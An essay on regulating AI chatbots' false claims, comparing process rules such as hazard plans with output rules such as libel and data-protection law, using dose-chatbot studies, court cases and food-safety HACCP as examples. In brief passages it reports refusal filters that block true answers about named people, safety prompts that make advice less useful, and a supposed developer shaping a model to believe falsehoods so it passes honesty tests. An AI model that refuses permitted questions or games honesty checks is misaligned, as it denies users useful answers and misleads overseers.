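# Regulating the process that produces AI models' claims instead of the claims themselves

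## What it means to regulate the process instead of the claim

Much of what AI language models write in answer to questions consists of claims, meaning statements of fact that can be true or false. Lawmakers who want fewer false claims have two broad options, output rules and process rules. Whether a firm has broken an output rule depends on what its model said. A court or agency decides that a statement is false and orders a remedy, as already happens under libel and data-protection law. Whether a firm has broken a process rule depends on how it built, tested or monitored the model. A firm can therefore break a process rule even if no user has received a false answer, or comply fully while its model still makes mistakes. Governments have applied process rules to meat and chemical plants for decades, and legal scholars now propose them for AI.

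A chatbot that answers the public's questions about medicine doses shows the difference. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a question from Reddit about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). The model approved taking 2,000 mg at once, twice a day. It checked only that the total stayed within the general maximum of 4,000 mg a day, but each dose was double the 1,000 mg that the researchers' rules allow at one time. That was a test, but Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died have sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive.

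An output rule could have applied to the paracetamol answer only after the chatbot produced it. An agency might then have fined the firm or ordered a correction, but the person asking might already have swallowed the tablets. A process rule could have applied earlier, requiring the firm to list overdose as a hazard and decide where in the system to catch it before building anything. Before release, the rule could have required a test on a few hundred dose questions. Once the chatbot was running, it could have required the firm to log and report wrong doses, which would have come too late for the first person who asked but might have helped later users. No official would have needed to read the answer itself. Whether any of these duties would have prevented the error depends on where it came from.

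### How a false claim gets into an answer

A developer starts by gathering an enormous amount of text. Errors can enter here even if every sentence in the text is true. The general limit of 4,000 mg of paracetamol a day is correct, but the US label for Tylenol Extra Strength sets the limit at 3,000 mg and the label for Regular Strength sets it at 3,250 mg. If the general figure appears in the training text far more often than the product figures, the model may well give it to someone taking Extra Strength. The model will also have learned an outdated label if the manufacturer revises it after the developer collects the text.

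Next the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and then adjusts it using people's ratings of its answers. *User Beware*, a case series on doses for patients with damaged kidneys, explains that a model not constrained to calculate approximates a dose by matching the question to examples in its training text, and that the ratings favour fluency and apparent helpfulness over numerical correctness. The paper adds that models draw their answers at random from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get different doses on different days.

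For ordinary painkillers, that randomness seems to be a smaller problem than wrong answers. Kousar and colleagues asked eight models 230 dose questions, five times each. Depending on the model, an average of 80.5% to 93.6% of runs matched the model's most common answer. GPT-5.6-terra, the most consistent model, was right on 54.8% of the questions. A regulator who checked only whether a chatbot's answers were consistent would learn very little about whether it tells people the right dose.

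Many firms that deploy a model add retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents, such as patient leaflets, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The search may pick the wrong leaflet, and the model may misapply the right one. Kousar and colleagues tried something close to this by supplying a fixed sheet of drug facts with every question. Accuracy rose, but the models became prone to overlooking missing information, such as how long ago the person took the last dose, and to giving a definite answer when there wasn't enough information for one.

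The deploying firm also writes standing instructions, usually called a system prompt. When the researchers told the models to check the dose, the timing and any gaps in the question, the models approved fewer forbidden doses, but their overall accuracy sometimes fell. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* similarly found that a system prompt meant to reduce harm made the advice less actionable for patients.

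The answer itself can fail without being strictly false. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* tested chatbots on HIV medicines. One of them, Doubao, falsely advised a gap of two hours between the drug rilpivirine and an antacid, where clinical guidelines require four. Asked about a missed dose of another drug, Biktarvy, ChatGPT replied that the patient should take it as soon as possible, but left out the 18-hour window on which the right decision depends. An output rule against false statements would catch the antacid answer but might well miss the Biktarvy one, since nothing in it is strictly untrue.

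Different firms usually control different parts of this path. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while the firm that adapts it for a particular job is often smaller and less technically able. Commercial secrecy keeps knowledge of risks from passing down the chain. Some risks appear only when one firm's model is combined with another firm's documents and instructions, so no company could have found them alone. A process rule for the dose chatbot therefore has to specify which firm must do what. For example, requiring the developer to test "the model" would not catch an out-of-date leaflet in the deploying firm's document store.

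### Methods, results and plans

Process rules vary considerably. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it intervenes. A technology-based rule applies while the firm is acting and prescribes the method. For instance, it might require a dose chatbot to pass every dose through a calculator that holds the label limits. A performance standard applies to the result and leaves the method to the firm. It might require the chatbot to approve no more than a stated share of forbidden doses. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to write, follow and update its own plan for controlling risks, with records that an inspector can read.

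On their account, which type suits a problem depends on how cheaply the government can measure the harm and how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time. Performance standards work where measurement is cheap. Where firms are alike and their technology is stable, the government can find a good method and prescribe it to everyone. Management-based regulation is most useful when neither condition holds, as in meat processing. Inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which can't detect microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after perishable meat has left the plant. Each plant also works somewhat differently. The US government therefore made the plants do the planning.

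To explain why a firm would plan honestly, Coglianese and Lazer treat planning as a decision in two stages. The firm decides whether to plan, then whether to carry out the plan. Planning costs the firm *C*, and carrying out the plan brings it a payoff *M*, which may be negative. The firm learns *M* only by planning, and until then knows only its expected value, E(*M*). The expected legal penalty is *P*₁ for having no plan and *P*₂ for having a plan and ignoring it.

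- If E(*M*) exceeds *C* and *M* is positive, the firm will plan and act without any law.
- If E(*M*) is less than *C* but *M* turns out positive, *P*₁ is enough, because a firm forced to look will act on what it finds.
- If E(*M*) exceeds *C* but *M* turns out negative, the firm plans willingly and then needs *P*₂ to make it follow through.
- If E(*M*) is less than *C* and *M* is negative, the regulator needs both penalties. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

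In the third case, a duty to fix known errors without an enforced duty to search for them rewards firms for not looking. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will turn up a saving of $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that planning turns up a problem the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, planning is worth minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to do it. The developer of a dose chatbot is presumably in much the same position. If it discovers that its model approves too many doses, it may have to delay the release or make the chatbot decline more questions, and users dislike both.

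### Whether AI is too varied to test

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this framework to AI and argue firmly for management. AI systems differ in design, training and above all use, and these keep changing, so a regulator cannot know enough to prescribe methods. Uniform performance tests also fail, because somebody has to specify the bad outcomes in advance. In a companion chapter, *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) imagine a restaurant that uses a model to relay orders to the kitchen. A test for that job is easy to write, but it no longer covers what matters once the restaurant lets the same model answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergens. Coglianese had put the measurement problem more bluntly, asking "Exactly how safe is safe enough?" in an earlier essay, The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*.

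Coglianese and Crum concede that a performance test can still be reasonable where a system has a narrow, well-defined job. *Leashes, not guardrails* gives the example of an AI-assisted car brake, which ought to pass the same test as any other brake. In the companion chapter, they say such standards might well apply to a general model used to give medical advice.

The dose chatbot falls within that concession. Two people working independently from public drug labels and a shared guide gave the same verdict on 222 of the 230 questions that Kousar and colleagues used, so these claims have right answers that people can find easily. The results also show why the choice of measure matters. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same overall accuracy, 53.0% and 54.3%, but of the 114 doses that the rules forbade, Qwen2.5-14B wrongly approved 16 and GPT-4o-mini 55. A chatbot that rejected every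 dose would have made no wrong approvals and scored 49.6%, higher than one of the eight models, but it would have been useless. Five of the eight were fairly small open models, so these results are weak evidence about the best systems on sale. A regulator could set a pass mark here, provided it counted wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals.

But people also ask general assistants about doses. These assistants answer questions about everything else too, and no regulator can write tests for all of it. The case for management-based rules is therefore much stronger for general assistants than for dose chatbots.

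Levy and Perl (2026) take the opposing view in *Bounding the Black Box*. They want a public authority to set an acceptable probability of failure for a defined range of inputs. A statistical tool would then compute an upper limit on the system's true failure rate without access to its internals. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They demonstrate the tool on an automatic braking system, so the two camps agree on brakes. They also admit that the tool's statistical assumption does not always hold, for example when language models are given misspelt text. Their complaint about existing law is harder to dismiss. No major framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and a management plan without one leaves that choice to the firm.

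### Which part carries the legal weight

In practice regulators mix the types. The US Department of Agriculture makes meat plants write and follow hazard plans, and also sets limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a mixture in the EU's AI Act too, where Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously and Article 15 sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and consistency, which serve as proxies for how well a system does its job. Article 17 also requires a quality management system. Coglianese and Crum accept mixing in fixed duties, such as pointing users to a crisis line when they ask about self-harm.

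So a reader who hears that a law is "process-based" still needs to know which breaches it penalizes. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to carry the plans out. Even so, Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of what they had planned. A court can change which breaches are penalized, as happened with the meat rules. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* standards exceeded the department's powers, in part because they measured contamination already on the raw meat when it reached the plant. The duty to plan was not at issue. A firm that licenses a model and builds a dose chatbot on it could raise much the same objection to a limit on false claims, since some of the errors were already in the model it licensed.

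Anyone who proposes a process control for AI claims should answer three questions. The first is whether the control reduces false claims. A firm can keep its hazard plan in perfect order while its chatbot still approves 2,000 mg of paracetamol, and The Regulatory Review essay warns that such duties can become rote paperwork.

The second question is whether anyone can measure the reduction. That requires a false-claim rate, which is the share of a model's claims in a defined set of uses that are false. A handful of researchers came close to measuring this for painkiller doses, using public labels. For a general assistant, there is no agreed list of uses in which to count claims.

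The third is whether the control keeps the state from deciding what is true. A duty to run tests and publish the results can let the firm or outside experts decide which answers are correct. If the regulator sets a pass mark, it needs an official answer key, and whether the firm is in breach then depends on what the model said in a test. This hardly matters for paracetamol, because the label already gives a figure that the authorities accept. A disputed point of history or vaccine policy has no such accepted answer, so whoever writes the key is judging the claims.

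## Rules that judge the claims themselves

Lawmakers had human speakers in mind when they wrote most of the output rules that now apply to AI. Libel law covers published falsehoods that damage someone's reputation. European data-protection law adds a duty to keep information about people accurate. Scholars have proposed wider duties of truthfulness, and since 2025 the US government has asked for "truth-seeking" models when it buys them. Several of these rules depend heavily on how the developer works.

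### How a libel case proceeds

In the US, someone who sues for libel must generally show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, published it to at least one other person, was at fault, and caused damage. The details vary by state.

Mark Walters, a radio host, failed on nearly all of this when he sued OpenAI. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, ChatGPT wrongly described the complaint as one against Walters for fraud and embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

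According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI suggested in its defence that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never count as statements of fact. If so, no chatbot built on a language model could libel anyone, because they all work this way. The court ruled on narrower grounds, which Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes at length. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, he had read its warnings, and the lawsuit he asked about was newer than the information in his version of the model, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking. That reasoning depends heavily on who is reading, and a parent asking about a child's medicine is in a very different position from a journalist who already suspects the answer.

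Publication is harder to prove for a chatbot than for a newspaper. Courts presume that somebody read a newspaper, which prints the same text for everyone, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a plaintiff who finds a falsehood on his own screen hasn't shown that anyone else received it. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, faced this problem when he sued Google in October 2025. He listed 22 false statements that he says its AI produced over about two months, including that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. To show that other people had seen false statements about him, he relied partly on the chatbot's own output, which stated that it had given them to 2,843,917 users.

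In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to rely on the chatbot's account of its own reach after alleging that everything else it said was made up. The Delaware Superior Court judge let the allegation stand because a claim has only to be possible at that stage. Such an account seems close to worthless to me as evidence, and Google's logs would be far better, if it kept them.

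Walters also lost because he conceded that he had suffered no damage. Starbuck alleges fear for his family's safety, and the Delaware court accepted emotional distress as enough for his case to proceed. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges a more tangible loss. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the firm they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, though the state had never sued it.

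None of the American cases still running has reached a verdict. The Delaware judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss Starbuck's suit against Google, so the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Starbuck had settled a similar suit against Meta in August 2025. Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent what appears to be the Wolf River case back to state court in January 2026, because Google had tried to move it to federal court too late. James Keene, an author who says he once worked undercover for the FBI, is suing Google in Illinois over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of his case proceed in September. His amended complaint of October 14 alleges that the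 summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women.

Whether a model's output can be libel is still unsettled. For the purposes of its motion in Delaware, Google assumed that it can be, so the judge did not have to decide.

### Fault and the developer's process

In American libel law, a private individual must usually prove at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. The Georgia court looked for evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and evidence that OpenAI fell short of them. Walters offered neither. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released ChatGPT knowing the model would make things up. The court rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, and nobody could then operate a language model.

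Public figures must also prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They need clear and convincing evidence of this about the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication, such as a newspaper editor who read the article. No employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so a plaintiff has to look at what the staff knew about the system and what they did about it.

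In *Walters*, that inquiry favoured the company. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce errors and warn users were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this. Starbuck, by contrast, says he complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, corresponded with a Google employee, and sent two letters that reached Google's legal department in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The judge in *Starbuck* held that a failure to act on such notices could help to prove malice. The ruling is weak evidence about who will win, since the court does not yet know what the letters contain, but it shows that the parties will argue about who received complaints, whether engineers could have fixed the problem, and why nobody did.

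So an American libel case applies an output rule that includes a process test. Liability requires fault as well as a false statement, and the records that a process rule would require, such as test results and complaint logs, are the natural evidence of fault. Goldman's blog describes a drawback of leaving the standard of care to litigation. A court that measures a firm against industry practice will usually find that the largest firm meets the standard, because that firm largely sets it. Smaller developers may not be able to afford the same precautions, and disputes over the standard are expensive.

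A statute requiring hazard plans could supply the benchmark that Walters lacked. It could also give developers that followed their plans a good defence, even against people they had seriously harmed.

### Germany's direct route

For two decades, German courts treated search engines as "indirect interferers", liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich refused to extend that treatment to Google's AI Overviews, which had wrongly tied two publishers to scams and shady business practices. According to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court reasoned that a list of links points to what others have written, while an overview combines sources into new assertions that may appear in none of them. Google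 built the system and controls it, so the court treated the assertions as Google's own. The earlier limit on liability existed because people could not use the internet without search engines, and the court thought they could manage without the overviews.

Google also argued that users should check the results themselves, but the court rejected this, noting that the overview read as a complete answer and carried no visible warning. According to the magazine Security Management, the court also denied AI statements the protection that a person's speech has. The injunction forbids Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. It is an interim order from a first-level court, and Google told Reuters that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar results under other German statutes, and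 the Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice.

This is much closer to a pure output rule. An injunction of this kind doesn't require proof of negligence, so it makes little difference how carefully Google tested the overviews. But Google can obey only by changing its process, whether by filtering its answers, correcting what the system retrieves, or no longer showing overviews for those names. Deleting a sentence, as a newspaper could, isn't enough because the model generates new answers, and a differently worded search may produce the same falsehood.

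### Accuracy in data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers false claims about people even if the claims don't harm their reputations. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This is partly a rule about outputs, because a false birth date is inaccurate however it was produced, and partly a rule about process, because the organisation must have some way to correct it.

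The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI under this article in April 2024. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely written that Holmen murdered two of his sons and was in prison for it, alongside true details such as his home town.

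By the time noyb filed the Norwegian complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people. This change stopped it from repeating the murder story, which a request for correction could not do. noyb filed anyway because the false association might remain inside the model even if users no longer saw it. OpenAI also cannot rely on its disclaimers here as it did in Georgia. A task force of European data-protection authorities wrote in May 2024 that warnings to users are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

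"Accuracy" has another meaning in machine learning, where developers use it for a model's agreement with a set of reference answers, called the "ground truth". In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) object that this reduces truth to agreement with whatever the data contain. A model picks up what people have written most often, and nobody has checked most of that against the facts. If a dose test's answer key used the general paracetamol limit for every product, a model that gave that limit to someone taking Tylenol Extra Strength would score as accurate, even though that product's label sets a lower one.

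### A standard against negligent falsehoods

Libel and data protection cover only claims about particular people or firms. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed a standard for AI statements on any subject. They distinguish truthfulness from honesty. For every statement *S*, a truthful system satisfies

*states(S) ⇒ true(S)*

while an honest system satisfies

*states(S) ⇒ believes(S)*.

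They think honesty is the wrong demand to enforce by itself, although it looks like the fairer one. Nobody can reliably tell what an arbitrary model believes, if it believes anything. A model under pressure to say something false could also pass an honesty test by coming to believe it, and a developer might arrange this on purpose.

"Truthful AI" (2021) proposes penalising only "negligent falsehoods", since no system can be right all the time. Evaluators would first ask whether a statement was unacceptably likely to be false, given its context and how confidently the system expressed it. They would then ask whether an AI system at the time could feasibly have recognised this with the information available. Why the system made the statement wouldn't matter. Penalties would rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood, and the standard could become stricter as the technology improved.

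The chatbot that approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once would probably fail, since another model in the same test showed that doing better was feasible, but the incomplete answer about Biktarvy would probably pass. Evans and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether an expert would consider the answer misleading, though this helps only users who think to ask.

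Evans and colleagues use "negligent" differently from the Georgia court in *Walters*. The court compared OpenAI's procedures with those of a careful publisher, while Evans and colleagues would compare the system's statement with what contemporary systems could have got right. A developer could therefore breach their standard despite excellent procedures, or meet it by luck despite careless ones.

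Certification bodies would apply the standard to systems before release, and adjudication bodies would apply it to statements that people reported afterwards. Adjudication is an output rule, while certification mixes process and output rules, since it controls release but may do so by judging a system's answers in a test. The clearest process rule in *Truthful AI* comes in its discussion of certifying some systems as honest, where the certifier could check that the developer had followed best practice during development.

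Both bodies would need to decide what is true, which Evans and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. On questions that experts can't settle, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, they would penalise overconfidence and allow any view that the system expressed with enough doubt. A model could even suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. They hope that users' impatience would keep developers from filling every answer with caveats. They also want evaluators to mark many rulings as provisional, and to understand each important topic at least as well as the system they are judging. Matching the system's understanding gets harder as models improve, and is hardest in the specialised subjects where users are least able to check claims themselves.

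### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues worry more about small errors, oversimplifications and one-sided answers in a confident tone than about obvious fabrications. They call such output "careless speech". A single instance may do no measurable harm, but they argue that careless speech degrades science, education and the facts that a democratic society shares over time. They see the greatest risk in errors that even experts may miss, whereas Evans and colleagues think that avoiding severe falsehoods would prevent much of the harm.

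They looked for an existing duty in EU law and found only scattered ones, often vague and mostly limited to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. The most promising precedent was a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions in its search engine. They propose a new duty to minimise careless speech, which would apply to providers of general-purpose models and of commercial products built on them. Providers would have to align their models with ground truth and revise their design goals so that answers draw on more varied and representative sources. Open, democratic processes would help determine what that alignment means.

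Despite the title, this is mostly a process rule. A provider would breach it by pursuing the wrong design goals or neglecting known methods that can improve reliability. Wachter and colleagues list several: careful selection and labelling of training data, sound benchmarks, long-term feedback from experts, audits, and possibly smaller models. A single false answer wouldn't necessarily be a breach.

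Regulating the process spares regulators from ruling on millions of claims, but it leaves them with a measurement problem. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the harms of careless speech are hard to quantify, and that removing every error before release would require a complete body of accepted truth to check against. A regulator could confirm that a provider had broadened its sources and consulted the public without knowing whether its models had become more truthful. More varied sources might even make some answers worse. For example, the product label should outweigh every other source on the maximum dose of paracetamol.

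### The US government as a buyer

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids slanting answers toward "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

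On its face, the first principle is the broadest kind of output rule, but the Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 guidance applies it mainly through documents. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and obtain an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the vendor built and tested the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. They can ask for more where they need it, including details of training and evaluations. The guidance sets no maximum rate of false claims. A vendor that fails to fix a breach can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

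This arrangement is easier to operate than a truth tribunal, and it binds only firms that want to sell to the government. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that political interests might capture whatever body judges truthfulness, and this arrangement is a fairly direct illustration of that danger. The order requires objectivity, but it also lists one side of a live political dispute as a source of distortion. Another administration could keep the wording about truth and change the example of distortion.

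### Victims, missing victims and refusals

Output rules have the advantage of responding to harm that has actually happened. If Wolf River proves its case, it can recover money for the contracts it lost, which it couldn't do under a process rule alone. Output rules also cover errors that nobody foresaw. Libel law, for example, can cover an invented government lawsuit against a solar contractor, an error that a hazard plan is unlikely to list. The developer remains free to choose the cheapest fix, and a court can order it to hand over internal records that a regulator might never think to request.

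These advantages depend on a victim who can identify the falsehood, prove the harm and afford to sue. Someone whom a chatbot misinforms about a dose cannot sue for libel, because the false statement was about a medicine, not about them. If they are injured, they or their family can sue for negligence or under product-liability law, as the parents in the epilepsy case have presumably done. If nobody is hurt, nobody sues, and the chatbot may well keep giving the same answer. A wrong date or a misdescribed study rarely gives anyone a reason to sue. Even a determined plaintiff waits a long time. Starbuck first complained in December 2023, and by the summer of 2026 he had established only that his case could continue.

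The best reason to keep output rules narrow is that someone has to decide what is true. Courts can usually manage this in libel cases, because the question is narrow, such as whether a lawsuit named Mark Walters, both sides can bring evidence, and the ruling applies only to that case. Under a general duty of truthfulness, someone would also have to rule on claims about economics, history and medicine, where a mistaken ruling could affect what millions of people read.

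Developers can also respond by answering less. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will stop naming businesses that they can't clearly identify. This is a search marketing writer's forecast, but there is some evidence of the same behaviour. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped partway through any answer that would have included certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI added a filter after complaints.

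Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a system that makes no statements trivially meets their standard, so they also want developers to aim for usefulness. Libel law creates no similar pressure to be useful. A firm can be liable for a false answer about Hood but not for refusing to discuss him, even when a user wants the true answer, which is that he was the whistleblower. The filter protects OpenAI from one plaintiff but leaves the model just as likely to make false claims about other people.

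## Hazard analysis and control points

OpenAI seems to have added its filter for Brian Hood's name only after complaints. Food regulators, by contrast, want firms to work out what could go wrong before anyone gets hurt and choose the step at which to stop it. This method is called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), and US law requires meat, poultry and juice producers to use it.

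The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the juice rule in 2001, after outbreaks of illness from juice. The FDA had also considered more inspections, compulsory pasteurization, warning labels and public education. It rejected more inspections because "safety cannot be effectively inspected into foods". An inspector sees a plant on one day, while the plant's own records can show a temperature drifting down over weeks. Untreated juice had carried compulsory warning labels since 1998, but producers covered by the new rule could no longer sell untreated juice just by labelling it. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes serves much the same purpose as those labels, and it wouldn't be an acceptable substitute for control under a rule modelled on HACCP.

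### The seven principles in an apple juice plant

The National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF), which advises US food agencies, sets out seven principles in its *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997). The FDA's *Juice Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point Hazards and Controls Guidance, First Edition* (2004) applies them to a plant that sorts, washes, grinds and presses apples, then pasteurizes and bottles the juice.

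1. Analyse the hazards. The plant's team lists what could harm a drinker at each step, then judges how severe and how likely each harm is. In the FDA's example it keeps the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7, the parasite *Cryptosporidium parvum*, patulin (a toxin from mould on damaged apples) and metal fragments from the grinder. It drops pesticides, because harmful residues are rare in US produce.
2. Find the critical control points, the steps at which control is essential. This plant has four: receiving the apples, removing bad ones, screening out metal and pasteurizing.
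3. Set a critical limit for each point. The pasteurizer must hold the juice at 160°F (71°C) or more for at least 6 seconds.
4. Monitor the limit. A recorder tracks the temperature continuously, and the operator looks at it every hour.
5. Decide in advance what to do when something misses the limit. The operator holds back the affected juice, adjusts the pasteurizer, and then treats the juice again or destroys it.
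6. Verify that the system works. Staff compare the recorder with a mercury thermometer every day, and someone reviews the logs within a week.
7. Keep records. The equivalent rule for meat, *§ 417.2 Hazard Analysis and HACCP Plan*, requires the actual values, so a column of ticks isn't enough.

The choice of step matters for patulin because pasteurization doesn't destroy it, so the plant has to keep it out of the juice. The plant accepts apples only with a supplier's guarantee that none had fallen to the ground, and an inspector then removes rotten ones from the belt. The FDA recommends backing such guarantees with farm visits or tests. An outdated leaflet in a dose chatbot's document store is the same kind of hazard, because a model that reads it correctly will still repeat the wrong figure.

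### A performance standard inside a process rule

The juice rule doesn't leave the strength of the treatment to the producer. Under *§ 120.24 Process controls*, a juice maker's plan must consistently achieve at least a "5 log" reduction in the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to occur in that juice. If *N*₀ is the number of microbes per gram before treatment and *N* the number after, the plan must ensure that

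*N* ≤ *N*₀ / 100,000.

Juice with 100,000 microbes per gram would end up with one per gram. The FDA expects untreated juice to contain far fewer, perhaps 10 or 100 per gram. Starting from 10 per gram, the treatment would leave about one microbe in every 10 kilograms.

This is a performance standard inside a process rule, since the producer still writes its own plan and can choose heat, ultraviolet light or high pressure. The meat rule similarly requires critical limits to be designed to meet the US Department of Agriculture's performance standards. The department's inspection service explained in *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) that such standards would measure whether plants' plans were working.

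A plant also needs to validate its limit with evidence that it achieves the reduction. An industry study found that 3 seconds at 160°F was enough for three kinds of bacteria in fruit juice. Neither that study nor a later one at the University of Wisconsin tested *Cryptosporidium*, which may resist heat better and has caused outbreaks from apple juice. The FDA therefore recommends 6 seconds for apple juice, and only for juice with a pH of 4.0 or less. Its example plan for orange juice, which targets *Salmonella*, uses 3 seconds. So the evidence for a limit applies to a particular microbe in a particular juice. The producer must validate its plan again at least once a year and whenever a change in the process could affect the hazards.

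### A plan for the dose chatbot

Suppose a firm licenses a general model, connects it to a collection of patient leaflets and uses it to advise the public on over-the-counter medicines. Its plan might look like the table below. Every limit and frequency is illustrative, and there is no evidence that meeting them would make a chatbot safe.

| Hazard | Control point | Critical limit (illustrative) | Monitoring | Corrective action | Verification | Record |
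|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated source: the leaflet predates a label change | Loading leaflets into the store | Every leaflet matches the current official label, confirmed within the past 24 hours | Software compares versions every night | Withdraw the leaflet, decline questions about the product, trace answers given since the change | Each month a pharmacist compares 50 leaflets with the labels | Version, date and result of each comparison |
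| Misread unit: milligrams become millilitres | Check on each draft answer before the user sees it | Every dose has a metric unit and agrees with the leaflet after conversion | Software checks every draft | Block the draft, refer the user to a pharmacist, correct the conversion | Each week staff submit 200 questions containing unit traps | Draft, leaflet passage, conversion, result |
| Invented dose | Check on each draft answer before the user sees it | Every dose and daily maximum appears in the leaflet for the named product | Software checks every draft | Block the draft, find out whether the search or the model failed | Each week staff submit 100 questions about products missing from the store | Draft, passage cited, reason for blocking |
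| Forbidden dose approved, such as 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once | Calculator that applies the label's limits | Single dose, gap between doses and 24-hour total all within the label; no approval if a figure is missing | Software runs the calculation for every request | Refuse approval, or ask for the missing figure | Before each release staff run questions with known answers | Figures extracted, limits applied, decision |
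| Correct dose, wrong person: an adult dose for a child, or a standard dose for someone with failing kidneys | Questions to the user before the model answers | No dose until the user has given age, pregnancy, kidney or liver disease, and other medicines | Software confirms that every question has an answer | Ask again, then refer the user to a pharmacist | Each month pharmacists read 100 conversations, looking for patients the questions missed | User's answers and the decision |

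Replacing an old leaflet only partly addresses the first hazard, because the model may also have learned the old advice in training. In *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), GPT-4o gave the outdated answer 39.4% of the time on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed. Showing a model the new advice doesn't fully solve this either. The main model tested in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) recognized 90.8% of 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations but fully incorporated only 58.5% of them into its updated advice. Explicitly instructing the model to prioritize the new guideline helped. The check on drafts therefore has to catch outdated doses as well as invented ones.

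*From Scores to Steps* (2025), which diagnoses models' mistakes in medical calculations, distinguishes unit errors caused by a missing conversion, a wrong conversion and a misunderstood unit label. Readers can also make unit errors. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) cites research on parents and other caregivers in which the odds of a dosing error were 4.6 times as high with teaspoons as with millilitres. The plan requires metric units because an answer in teaspoons can be true and still lead to an overdose.

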